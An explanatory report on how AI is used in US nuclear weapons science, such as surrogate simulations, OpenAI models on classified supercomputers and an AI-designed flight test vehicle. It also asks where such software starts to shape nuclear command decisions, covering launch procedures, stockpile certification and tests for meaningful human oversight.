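# AI in nuclear science and AI in nuclear command: where the line is drawn and who checks it

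## How nuclear weapons work is divided, and how a launch order is given

Nuclear weapons work in the United States is divided between government scientists and the armed forces. The scientists design the warheads and check every year that the ageing ones would still work and would not go off by accident. The armed forces hold the missiles, submarines and bombers, and run the network of sensors, command posts and radios through which a president would order their use. Artificial intelligence (AI) is entering both kinds of work. For the scientists it is mostly another tool for simulation and analysis. For the military it raises the question of how close software may come to the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Where a piece of software fits depends on who does each job and on the order of steps after a warning.

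### Two departments, one stockpile

The Department of Defense, also called the "Department of War" since September 2025, operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear warheads and sets the military requirements for the warheads. The Department of Energy designs, produces and maintains the warheads, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, does this work and oversees the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. It also handles non-proliferation and reactors for the Navy. NNSA requested $32.80 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

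The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so its weapons laboratories have to vouch for decades-old warheads without detonating one, work known as stockpile stewardship. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes how designers and engineers do this with experiments, computer simulations and data from the old tests. They use the same evidence to judge how a warhead is ageing and to certify any change to it.

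Each year, the work ends with letters certifying the stockpile. The three laboratory directors each write one, as does the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command that plans and would carry out nuclear operations. The secretaries of energy and defence send the letters unchanged to the president with their own comments, according to Sandia Lab News' *Labs Director ‘absolutely confident in the stockpile’* (2025). In the article, Laura McGill, who runs Sandia, calls this certification her laboratory's most important responsibility. When GAO, the congressional audit office, described the cycle in 2007, it took about 14 months, and one of the questions was whether any weapon type needed an underground test.

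A bad simulation result has to get past several teams and two departments over fourteen months before it reaches the president, whereas the launch chain allows about half an hour.

### From sensor to crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of attack, support a leader's decision and transmit the order. It grew piece by piece, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the requirement on all of them as "always/never", meaning that crews must always be able to carry out a president's launch order and no weapon may ever launch or detonate without one.

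The threat of a large missile attack from Russia shaped this chain. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. If the president wants to fire before the warheads land, every step has to fit into that time.

Satellites are the first to detect a missile attack. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) picks up the heat of rocket motors within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missiles in mid-flight. Computers do the detecting and tracking. They have been used in air defence since at least the 1950s, when the American system SAGE connected its control centres through one of the first computer networks.

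The next step is attack assessment, and the system for it is centred at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Its software merges the satellite and radar data to establish whether an attack on North America, or on US forces or allies, is under way. To guard against false alarms, the system checks for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles ("dual phenomenology"). Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, must then judge the result. Hays (2026) points out in *On the Precipice* that, to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch, the United States kept this job separate from the command that would fire the weapons.

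If the warning appears credible, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon convenes a series of secure conferences, in which the participants follow a script. They use the early conferences to assess the data, and a missile attack conference to confirm the details and go through the responses with the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and STRATCOM. They use a final conference to oversee the sending of orders. The officers on the line advise and inform. General Mark Milley, then chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command.

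The president can then choose a prepared war plan or, if there is time, ask STRATCOM to draw up another. A military aide who stays close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds a book of the prepared plans. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The president can also wait, because submarines at sea might well survive the attack. The US government deliberately does not disclose whether its plans lean towards firing on warning, after the first detonations or only after the whole attack.

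To give the order, the president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card called the "biscuit", which he is supposed to carry at all times. The codes only confirm his identity.

The Pentagon command centre and STRATCOM turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order, and send it simultaneously by satellite, ultra-high-frequency radio and very-low-frequency signals, which penetrate seawater so that submarines can receive the order without surfacing and giving away their position. The Navy's E-6B aircraft can transmit the very-low-frequency signals from a long trailing wire. Encrypting and relaying messages is conventional automation.

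The crews who receive the launch message check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm and act independently, and no one person knows enough to complete the arming. Most US weapons also have a permissive action link, an electronic lock that opens only with an authenticated command. Hays observes that engineers built these locks partly to slow the process down. A land-based missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back after launch. If the whole process has 30 minutes and the president takes 10, about 20 are left for detection, assessment, transmission and the crews' procedures combined.

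Computers already do much of the work at both ends of the chain. The steps in between, where people judge a warning, confer, choose and authorise, are far less automated, and the dispute over AI is mostly about them. The half-hour applies to only one scenario. If a nuclear war grew out of a conventional conflict in Europe, or if the United States were considering first use, the president might have much more time, and the case for faster software would then be weaker.

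### Who may order use

In the United States, only the president has the authority to order a nuclear launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to NSC-30, a 1948 National Security Council document, and describes it as largely a policy tradition, though officials often cite the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. The Defense Department reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024. Hays at one point says the defence secretary shares this authority, using the old term "National Command Authority", but elsewhere he too calls the president the sole authority, which matches the official documents.

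Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers are required to follow it only if it is legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. If the command centres on the ground stop working, a flag officer aboard an airborne command post may direct nuclear operations under classified procedures.

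Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start Nuclear War* that past reforms were meant to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers. The codes, paired crews and electronic locks serve that purpose. They don't prevent a president from giving a valid order based on bad information, and AI in the warning and advisory steps could make that failure more or less likely.

Less is publicly known about launch authority in other countries. Russia's published doctrine reserves the decision to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have their own briefcases, but it is unclear from outside whether an order needs them. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack has killed the leadership. China puts its nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, and it is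 also unclear how far the chairman could act alone. The French president and the British prime minister can each decide alone. The prime minister also writes "letters of last resort" that tell each Trident submarine's captain what to do if all communication is lost; Hays knows of no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control* lists India's command body as the Nuclear Command Authority and Pakistan's as the National Command Authority. In India, a political council under the prime minister authorises use. In Pakistan, the prime minister chairs a body that includes military chiefs and civilian ministers.

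### A network under replacement

Much of the American network dates from the Cold War, and the Pentagon is replacing it piece by piece. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The main replacements, with dates from Cortino and Murphy and the Congressional Research Service, are these:

| Job | Present system | Replacement | Expected |
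|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warning from space | SBIRS satellites | Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared satellites | First launch planned for 2026, polar satellites for 2028 |
| Hardened satellite communications | Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | First operational capability by 2032 |
| Airborne command centre for national leaders | E-4B | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |
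| Radio relay to submarines | E-6B | E-130J | From the late 2020s, while the Navy keeps the E-6B flying until 2038 |

Dates like these tend to slip, and several programmes already have cost and schedule trouble. Part of the problem has been divided responsibility, since military services and commands each own pieces of the network. The defence secretary did not put the STRATCOM commander in charge of the whole network until 2018.

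The important change for AI is the move from analogue to digital equipment, because older hardware left little for software to do. Hays describes the new communications satellites as modular and designed so that AI can be integrated later. The new ground system for missile warning, FORGE, is meant to improve how sensor data is merged. AI can therefore be added to nuclear command as part of an upgrade, without anyone separately deciding to put it there.

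### Four things people call AI

"AI" is a loose word for at least four kinds of software, and they differ most in how anyone could test them.

In a system with fixed rules, a programmer has written down every condition. For example, the system raises an alert if a heat source stays above a certain brightness for a certain time. The same input gives the same output. Such systems do fail, as in 1980, when a faulty computer chip produced a false warning of Soviet attack, but engineers can read the logic, trace the fault and check the repair.

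A trained classifier has no such list of conditions. Developers show it many labelled examples, and it learns to sort new cases into a fixed set of categories, such as "missile" and "not a missile". Its reliability therefore has to be estimated statistically. Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A thousand flawless trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3%. With ten thousand events a year, there could still be about thirty errors. The estimate also holds only if future events resemble the test cases, which is hard to ensure because nobody has recordings of a real large-scale nuclear missile attack.

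Language models generate text in reply to text, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. Their answers don't fall into a fixed set of categories that testers can score. A small change in a question's wording can change the answer, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Testers can try thousands of prompts and have experts grade the replies, but they learn mainly how the model handles similar prompts, and a staff officer in a crisis may well ask something different.

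An agent is usually a language model with tools and permission to use them. It can run code, search a database or send a message, look at the result and carry on until it has finished a task. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with no chance to recover, completes a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. The harm a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions. The same agent could waste a night of computer time at a weapons laboratory or, with access to a command network, send a false report to people who have minutes to act on it. Testing the model by itself doesn't reveal this, so testers also have to reproduce the setting in which the agent will work.

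The existing safeguard for nuclear command systems is certification, which Hays describes as a formal process for ensuring that a system performs exactly as intended, even in a crisis or under attack. The SBIRS warning satellites have passed it. The detailed certification rules are classified, but a standard of "exactly as intended" best suits systems that follow fixed rules, because their intended behavior is written down in full. A classifier could at most be certified to a stated error rate. Hays argues that commercial and AI-enhanced satellite networks already strain the older idea of certifying a closed system from end to end, and he leaves open how to certify AI tools that merge warning data or support a decision.

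## What AI does in nuclear science and engineering

Scientists at weapons laboratories expect a physics simulation to be somewhat wrong, whereas a certified command system must perform "exactly as intended". Much of stockpile stewardship consists of finding out how wrong the simulations are. The scientists have to do the same for the AI tools they are now adding, which range from neural networks that replace slow simulations to language models that help draft safety documents.

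### How a surrogate model works

A physics simulation divides an object into many small cells and calculates how heat, pressure and motion pass between them at each tiny time step. A hard problem can take a supercomputer days. A surrogate model is a substitute for the simulation that needs much less computation. To build one, engineers run the full simulation on a sample of cases, varying inputs such as temperature or thickness, and train a neural network on the inputs and answers. If *f*(*x*) is the simulation's answer for inputs *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the network's, training adjusts the network to make the sum of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² over the sample as small as possible. The network is fast because it handles a new case with one fixed series of multiplications and additions, with no time steps. To estimate its error, engineers hold back some simulation runs during training and compare *g*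 with *f* on those.

Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, NNSA's plan for AI in its simulation programme, report surrogate models that run up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, "with only limited degradation in accuracy". They don't quantify the degradation, which a designer would need to know. According to *AI*, the Department of Energy's public page on national security uses, surrogates already speed up stockpile simulations.

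A thousandfold speed-up also excludes the computing needed for training. Ahrens and colleagues write that a good model typically needs tens of thousands to millions of training samples. Suppose a designer runs the full simulation 20,000 times to train a surrogate that is a thousand times faster, then uses it on a million cases. This takes as much computing as 20,000 + 1,000,000/1,000 = 21,000 full runs. The simulation alone would need a million, so the real gain is about 48-fold. For 20,000 cases or fewer, the surrogate saves nothing. Surrogates are therefore much better suited to searching through huge numbers of possible designs than to answering a single hard question.

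But searching with a surrogate also favors designs whose performance it overestimates. Suppose the surrogate's errors scatter at random with a standard deviation of 2%, and the designer picks the best-looking of a million candidates that are actually equally good. The winner will look almost 10% better than it is, because it is the candidate with the most favorable error. To detect this, the designer has to run the finalists through the full simulation.

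A surrogate can also mislead when it is used outside the range it was fitted to. Suppose a block of metal starts at 100 degrees above room temperature and is 100·*e*^(−*t*) degrees above it after *t* hours. At zero, one and two hours, it is 100, 36.8 and 13.5 degrees above room temperature. A parabola through these three points is a decent surrogate for the first two hours, never more than about 3 degrees off. But at five hours the true figure is 0.7 degrees and the parabola gives 184, which is hotter than the block was at the start.

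A neural network is far more flexible than a parabola, but the data doesn't constrain it outside the training range either. Ahrens and colleagues propose building physical laws into the model and its training. One way is to penalize any answer that violates conservation of energy. This would reject the 184 degrees, but it might well accept 5 degrees, which is also wrong but looks like ordinary cooling.

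### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

On 30 January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on its newest supercomputer, Venado. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The laboratory planned to move the machine to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would share it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1 or another model from the same series.

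Los Alamos moved Venado later that year, and on 28 August NNSA (2025) announced that the models were running on the classified network for all three laboratories. NNSA described them as OpenAI's latest o-series models, and Los Alamos named o3 in its own version of the notice.

The stated purposes changed somewhat between the two announcements. OpenAI's January list mostly covered disease, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics. The company described the laboratories' nuclear security work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and said it would review such uses selectively. NNSA's August list included the ageing of plutonium, which directly affects whether old warheads still work.

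Neither list contains results. The August notice mentions breakthroughs in materials science, disease treatment and the power grid during Venado's first year of operation, but NNSA credits them to the computer, not to OpenAI's models. The notice is good evidence that a commercial language model ran on a classified computer at a weapons laboratory, but it doesn't show how well the model performed.

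Installing a model on such a machine is slow. In a September 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams writes that an industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading its model onto Venado. He doesn't name the company or the model. The laboratories' classified computers are "air-gapped" (not connected to outside networks), so the model's outputs stay with the government. Commercial developers release new models every few months, so a laboratory that needs most of a year to install one will usually be running an old one.

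In 2026, NNSA authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Williams said at the time that NNSA had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years, but that with AI the government "can no longer set the pace".

In July 2026 NNSA (2026) presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. NNSA expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028, and wants the machines to run AI agents as well as ordinary simulations. There is much less evidence that the weapons programme already uses agents. In 2025, Los Alamos researchers who study how materials fracture hoped to automate parts of their work with agents and the laboratory's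 own large models, an idea one of them called "a ChatGPT for science".

The same chips worry some of the people who run the simulations. Physics simulations depend on double-precision arithmetic, which lets computers handle very large and very small numbers without losing accuracy to rounding, because a small rounding error can grow over many time steps. AI work gets little benefit from it. By some measures, double-precision performance has fallen in Nvidia's Rubin chips, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing. Steve Monk, who manages Sandia's high-performance computing team, called the outlook "a bit stressful", and Sandia has been testing chips from an Israeli start-up, NextSilicon. If precise simulations become harder to run, the surrogates trained on their results will get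 worse too.

### The Genesis Mission and Aires Tide

Much of this work now belongs to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one platform. Scoles (2026), in *Genesis is sold as AI for science*, counted seven challenges on nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 that the department first released. The department and other agencies have since extended the list to 33. Six of the titles in the department's *Genesis Mission*, including "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems", concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats.

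Most of the Genesis challenges are civilian. After a year, about 15 agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But by late November 2026 Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for Genesis, and both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

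The most concrete result on the weapons side is Aires Tide, an 11-foot, cone-shaped flight test vehicle. It is not a weapon but carries instruments to measure the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. According to Williams, engineers gave the AI model the specifications for the vehicle and its payload, and it produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's classified supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model then refined the design over several rounds. The engineers made the final choice and checked it against the original requirements.

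NNSA's plant in Kansas City, through a satellite site in Albuquerque, printed the body by using lasers to fuse nickel-chromium alloy powder layer by layer. The sections were nested inside one another so that the printer could make them all at once. In May 2026, scientists dropped the vehicle twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah, and NNSA (2026) called both flights successful.

The vehicle was built and flown, but the claims about cost and time are harder to judge. NNSA says Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it made the comparison. Williams says a test vehicle usually costs $1 million to $2 million and puts the saving per flight test at "perhaps a tenfold reduction". NNSA's figure may cover only the vehicle, and Williams's the whole test. NNSA also changed the design and manufacturing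 methods at the same time, and Williams himself calls printing the whole body in one go an enormous time-saver. To find out how much AI contributed, NNSA would have to print a vehicle that people had designed without it.

Williams wants to use the approach for much more than test vehicles. He writes that Genesis will help improve warhead designs, find new strategic materials and speed up production. He also wants new kinds of nuclear weapon beyond those already planned. He separates this work from the decision to use a weapon, which he says is for the president alone.

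Herbert Lin, a Stanford security researcher whom Scoles interviewed, sees AI in the weapons laboratories as the next step in their long history of computing. That view fits surrogates, which do an old job faster, better than it fits Aires Tide, a vehicle whose "principal designer was another machine", according to Williams. In announcing the same project, NNSA wrote of keeping "human judgment firmly at the center". Both accounts can be true if the engineers could actually have rejected the design and knew enough to do so.

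### Parts, code, detection and reactors

AI could also help on the factory floor. Ahrens and colleagues describe software that would screen parts for defects in real time, much as AI helps doctors read medical scans. But NNSA often makes small numbers of unique parts, and one failure can be catastrophic. If a classifier catches all 30 known defective parts in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, by the same rule of thumb as before (3/*n*). The planners list their sparse data as a research problem.

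Computer code is easier to check, because programmers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the answers. At Oak Ridge, another Energy Department laboratory, researchers connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer. AlphaEvolve generates variants of existing code, and the researchers test them for speed, energy use and correctness. Oak Ridge computer scientist Oscar Hernandez says in MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that work that could have taken months or even years took "something like days". This is one researcher's estimate, and it does not come from the weapons programme.

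Hernandez's team also found that a lot depended on how they defined the goal. They had to reward correctness explicitly, and they steered the system towards mixed precision, which means doing some of the arithmetic with fewer digits. This is a sensible way to speed up a program, but it can easily introduce small errors, which is one reason experts still have to test the code before anyone uses it in a scientific application.

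Public descriptions of AI for detecting illicit nuclear material mostly cover its intended uses, not measured results. Scoles reports that Genesis will combine data from sensors, simulations and intelligence to spot a possible nuclear or radiological attack, help trace recovered radioactive material to its source, and search satellite images and other data for signs that such material is going missing. Because real cases are so rare, a measured result would have to include the rate of false alarms. If one container in a million holds smuggled material, a detector that catches 99% of such material and wrongly flags 1% of innocent containers will give about 10,000 false alarms in a million scans and, most likely, one true alarm.

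International safeguards have the same problem and also a political one. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep civilian nuclear material in civilian use. They review accounting records, camera footage and satellite images, and software could sort much of this. A classifier's score might help inspectors decide where to look, but a state under suspicion will want to see the evidence, so the score could hardly serve as the finding itself.

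Civil reactor engineers use AI more openly. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, says it uses AI to check plans and designs and to help with permit paperwork for the Natrium reactor it is building in Wyoming. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory built the reference models that the US nuclear regulator uses to evaluate Natrium. He told Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets a job, such as drafting safety documents, "between 70 and 90% of the way there", and that the expert is still responsible for examining the work.

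Harter's range of 70 to 90% is his own impression, and no one has measured it. It also doesn't mean that the work has shrunk by that much, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance which parts of a document are wrong and has to read all of it. If the company and the regulator's advisers come to rely on similar models, both could miss the same mistake.

With a $906,382 grant from the Department of Energy, Laura de Sousa Oliveira at the University of Wyoming and colleagues at Idaho are trying to better predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. They will use a language model only to connect existing, trusted programs, pass data between them and catch common errors. The model won't do the physics calculations itself, so the researchers can check each program separately, and the model's most likely mistakes are bookkeeping errors, such as passing the wrong number from one program to the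 next. The researchers hope the work will lead to fewer costly experiments and faster licensing, but they haven't reported any results yet.

### Checking a model without a nuclear test

Validation means comparing a model's predictions with experiments. For a surrogate there are two gaps to measure, one between the surrogate and the simulation and one between the simulation and the real object. The total error can be as large as the two added together:

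|surrogate − reality| ≤ |surrogate − simulation| + |simulation − reality|

If a surrogate stays within 1% of the simulation, and the simulation stays within 4% of experiment, the surrogate may differ from experiment by up to 5%. More training runs can reduce the 1% but not the 4%, because the surrogate learns the simulation's mistakes. This matters in weapons work, where Ahrens and colleagues expect simulations to supplement the training data because full-scale experiments are few and underground test data is limited.

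The laboratories can still check their models against many kinds of physical evidence. They can examine aged components, detonate conventional explosives, fire Livermore's National Ignition Facility laser at small targets, and fly replicas of a weapon that contain no fissile material. Such experiments can reveal a wrong value for a material's strength, a programming mistake or a badly trained surrogate. None of them reproduces the full nuclear explosion of a warhead, so for that scientists rely on the records of nuclear tests up to 1992.

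The old records are less independent than they look, because scientists have used them to adjust the simulations. A model with as many adjustable numbers as tests can often be made to match every test exactly, just as a straight line can be drawn through any two points, so the match proves very little. A simulation might also overestimate one effect and underestimate another, yet still give the right total for every old test. These errors would no longer cancel out if a changed part altered only one of the effects.

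The usual remedy is to tune the model on some of the tests and check whether it predicts the results of the rest. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, Genesis plans to digitise eight decades of nuclear research into a secure, searchable database. This could help, because some of the old measurements may never have been used in a simulation. But the laboratories would have to decide early which data to keep out of training, since a large model trained on the whole archive could not be fairly tested on any of it.

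Holding back some test results to check a model doesn't help when the question lies outside anything anyone has tested. Warheads are now older than any that the United States exploded, so a simulation of their ageing has to extrapolate, like the parabola at five hours, though with much better physics behind it. Scientists can measure the behaviour of aged plutonium in the laboratory, but they have to calculate its effect on the whole device.

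Ahrens and colleagues write that until researchers have made AI methods more trustworthy, high-consequence decisions will require either limiting the AI to validated solutions or having a person check and approve its work. The first option is the stronger safeguard, because an expert can spot an impossible result, such as a cooling block of metal that heats up, but has little to go on when an answer is plausible and no experiment exists to contradict it. A small change to an existing warhead stays close to what past tests covered. The new kinds of weapon that Williams hopes for could be further from it, and AI can generate such designs much faster than anyone can find evidence that they would work.

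## Where technical support becomes part of a decision

Suppose a weapons laboratory builds a surrogate model that predicts the damage from a nuclear explosion, and a year later military planners copy it onto their own network to compare targets. The code hasn't changed, but an error in it would now affect a war plan. Whether the model still counts as a scientific tool depends on where one draws the line between nuclear science and nuclear command.

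Existing practice gives little help in deciding when technical support becomes part of a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) describes a workshop whose attendees knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in NC3. One could draw the line by who runs the software (an institution test), which step of the launch chain it performs (a function test), or whether its output could change what a leader hears or does (an influence test). These tests often give different results.

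### Three tests

The institution test classifies software by the institution that has it. Software at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia counts as science, and software at STRATCOM, NORAD or the Pentagon's command centre counts as nuclear command. An auditor could apply the test using contracts and network diagrams, without understanding the software. But the test would count STRATCOM's payroll and office-supply software as nuclear command, and it would count a laboratory's results as science no matter who used them.

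For the function test there is an official list to start from. US doctrine divides the president's control of nuclear operations into five functions, which retired Air Force general Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sets out:

- **Force management:** assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces.
- **Planning:** writing and changing the plans for using nuclear weapons.
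- **Situation monitoring:** collecting, assessing and passing on information about forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and "worldwide events of interest".
- **Decision-making:** reviewing the situation and consulting about the use of nuclear weapons.
- **Force direction:** carrying out the decision, which can include stopping an attack or disabling weapons.

Taken literally, the list covers almost everything. A catalogue of spare parts counts as force management, and a daily news summary counts as situation monitoring. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) concentrates on a narrower set of subsystems: strategic warning, decision support (software that informs or recommends while a person formally chooses) and adaptive targeting. A usable function test would at least leave out force management and count only software that performs part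 of the other four functions.

The influence test has two questions. Would a different output change what a leader is told or chooses? If so, could a person check the output in the time available? If the output matters and nobody can check it in time, the software is part of the decision, whoever owns it. One reason for looking at software this way comes from Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, who argue that decision-support systems are as urgent a problem as autonomous weapons, because time pressure, limited attention and opaque software can sideline the people who formally remain in charge.

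A human operator's presence doesn't guarantee an effective check. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) gives two examples from conventional warfare. In 2003 the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were involved. According to reports, Israel's Lavender system, which identifies targets, had a high error rate and its operators had too little time to verify its recommendations.

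The options an AI system leaves out can also affect a decision. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that omit more creative solutions. An adviser can check whether each listed option would work, but would find it much harder to notice that one is missing.

The first question of the influence test is also easy to misapply. Suppose one language model summarises both the satellite data and the radar data, and either summary alone would alarm the president's advisers. Changing one summary then makes no difference, so a reviewer who tries them one at a time would conclude that neither has any influence. The reviewer has to change all of the model's outputs together. Relying on one model also weakens safeguards that use two separate checks. Two independent checks that each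 miss an error one time in 100 will both miss it only one time in 10,000, but if both rely on the same model, they could both miss it as often as one time in 100.

### Six hard cases

The cases below are hypothetical, although militaries already use general language models. "Strong" influence means an error could change what a leader hears or chooses before anyone could realistically catch it.

| Case | Institution test | Function test | Influence test |
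|---|---|---|---|
| Model that helps certify a warhead | Science | Outside the launch chain | Weak, since reviewers have months |
| Weapon-effects model reused in target planning | Science where built, command where used | Planning | Strong if planners revise options during a crisis |
| Laboratory analysis of a foreign weapon, used in an intelligence briefing | Science | Situation monitoring | Strong if time is short or the caveats get lost |
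| Maintenance prediction for NC3 equipment | Command | Outside, once force management is left out | Usually weak, since engineers can inspect the part |
| Cyber defence of NC3 networks | Command | Inside if it can block messages | Strong if it acts by itself |
| General military language model | Neither | None when bought, situation monitoring when analysts use it | Possibly strong, and hard to see |

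The institution test works least well for maintenance and foreign weapons. Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want AI to help with maintenance and logistics as well as with processing intelligence. If a model predicts that a generator at a radar site will soon fail, a technician can inspect it, and a wrong prediction usually wastes a trip and a spare part. In a bad case, the model misses a real fault and the radar shuts down during a crisis. Officers would know the radar was off, but they would have only one of the two kinds of sensor they use to confirm an attack.

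A laboratory's analysis of a foreign weapon can do more harm, even though all of it counts as science under the institution test. Suppose scientists use a model to estimate, from images and flight data, a 60% chance that a new missile can carry a nuclear warhead. Intelligence staff shorten this to "nuclear-capable" for a briefing. If that missile is in the air a year later, the president may have minutes to guess what it carries, too little time for anyone to redo weeks of analysis. Shanahan considers AI in warhead design valuable and low in risk. That seems right for a country's own warheads, but the same scientists might also use the same software to study an adversary's.

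A small error in a model of weapon effects can change how many warheads a plan requires. Suppose planners want a 95% chance of destroying a target, and the model estimates that each warhead has an 80% chance, independently of the others. Two warheads are then enough, since 1 − 0.2² = 96%. If the true figure is 70%, two warheads achieve only 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and the planners need a third. The president would probably never see the 80%, only an option with a certain number of warheads and an estimate of the deaths. Planners who prepare such an option in peacetime can compare the model with full simulations, but they probably can't do so if they have to draw up a new option during a crisis.

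Whether a cyber defence tool becomes part of a decision depends on what it has permission to do. An operator can fairly easily overrule a tool that only sends alerts, but not one that isolates suspicious traffic within a second. If such a tool wrongly blocks one genuine message in a million on a network that carries ten million a day, it loses ten genuine messages a day, and hardly any of them matter. But it was trained on peacetime traffic, and crisis traffic is different, so it may block far more messages when they are most important. Chatham House calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions generally. Even without making recommendations, the tool could determine which warnings reach the president.

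There is still a serious argument for letting AI defend the network without waiting for a person: if an attack takes seconds, a person may respond too late. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, said in August 2026 that AI may help adversaries improve cyberattacks and speed up targeting in ways that leave less time to decide, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

### From a laboratory result to the president

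Certification is the only one of the six cases that falls on the scientific side under all three tests, mostly because of the slow annual stockpile assessment.

Suppose Los Alamos uses a surrogate to predict how an ageing component will behave over the next five years. Errors can enter with the data, if the few components that technicians have examined are not typical, and again when the surrogate extrapolates to ages that nobody has measured. The designer would probably notice a badly trained network, but not a mistake that the surrogate inherited from the full simulation. The result then becomes one of many in an assessment that, according to the laboratory, is about 100 pages long and has more than 1,000 contributing staff.

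Experts from outside the laboratory review the assessment next. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory's head to appoint at least one "red team," including experts from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment and report to the head. NNSA may also, but does not have to, set up a "dual validation team" of weapons experts from the laboratory that is not responsible for the warhead. This team gets all the inspection data and underground test data, and must do its own calculations and pursue its own experiments. It is probably the group most likely to catch a bad surrogate, because it can arrive at a different answer. McGill told Sandia Lab News in 2025 that three independent teams at Sandia make their own assessments.

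AI could make these teams less independent than they look. Researchers from all three laboratories share Venado and the OpenAI models on it. If two teams use the same surrogate, or write their programs with help from the same language model, they may reach the same wrong answer. The law requires "independent calculations" but has no rule on whether two teams may share an AI model.

Each director then reports to the secretary of energy and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, by 1 December. *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (Mason, 2021), by the director of Los Alamos, explains that the laboratory's letter is ready each September. The report has to cover the red team's findings and any investigations of significant problems. It must also state concisely whether the laboratory's "science-based tools and methods" are adequate, and mention anything that makes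 an accurate assessment harder. So a director with doubts about an AI tool has an obvious place to raise them, provided the staff have told the director they used it.

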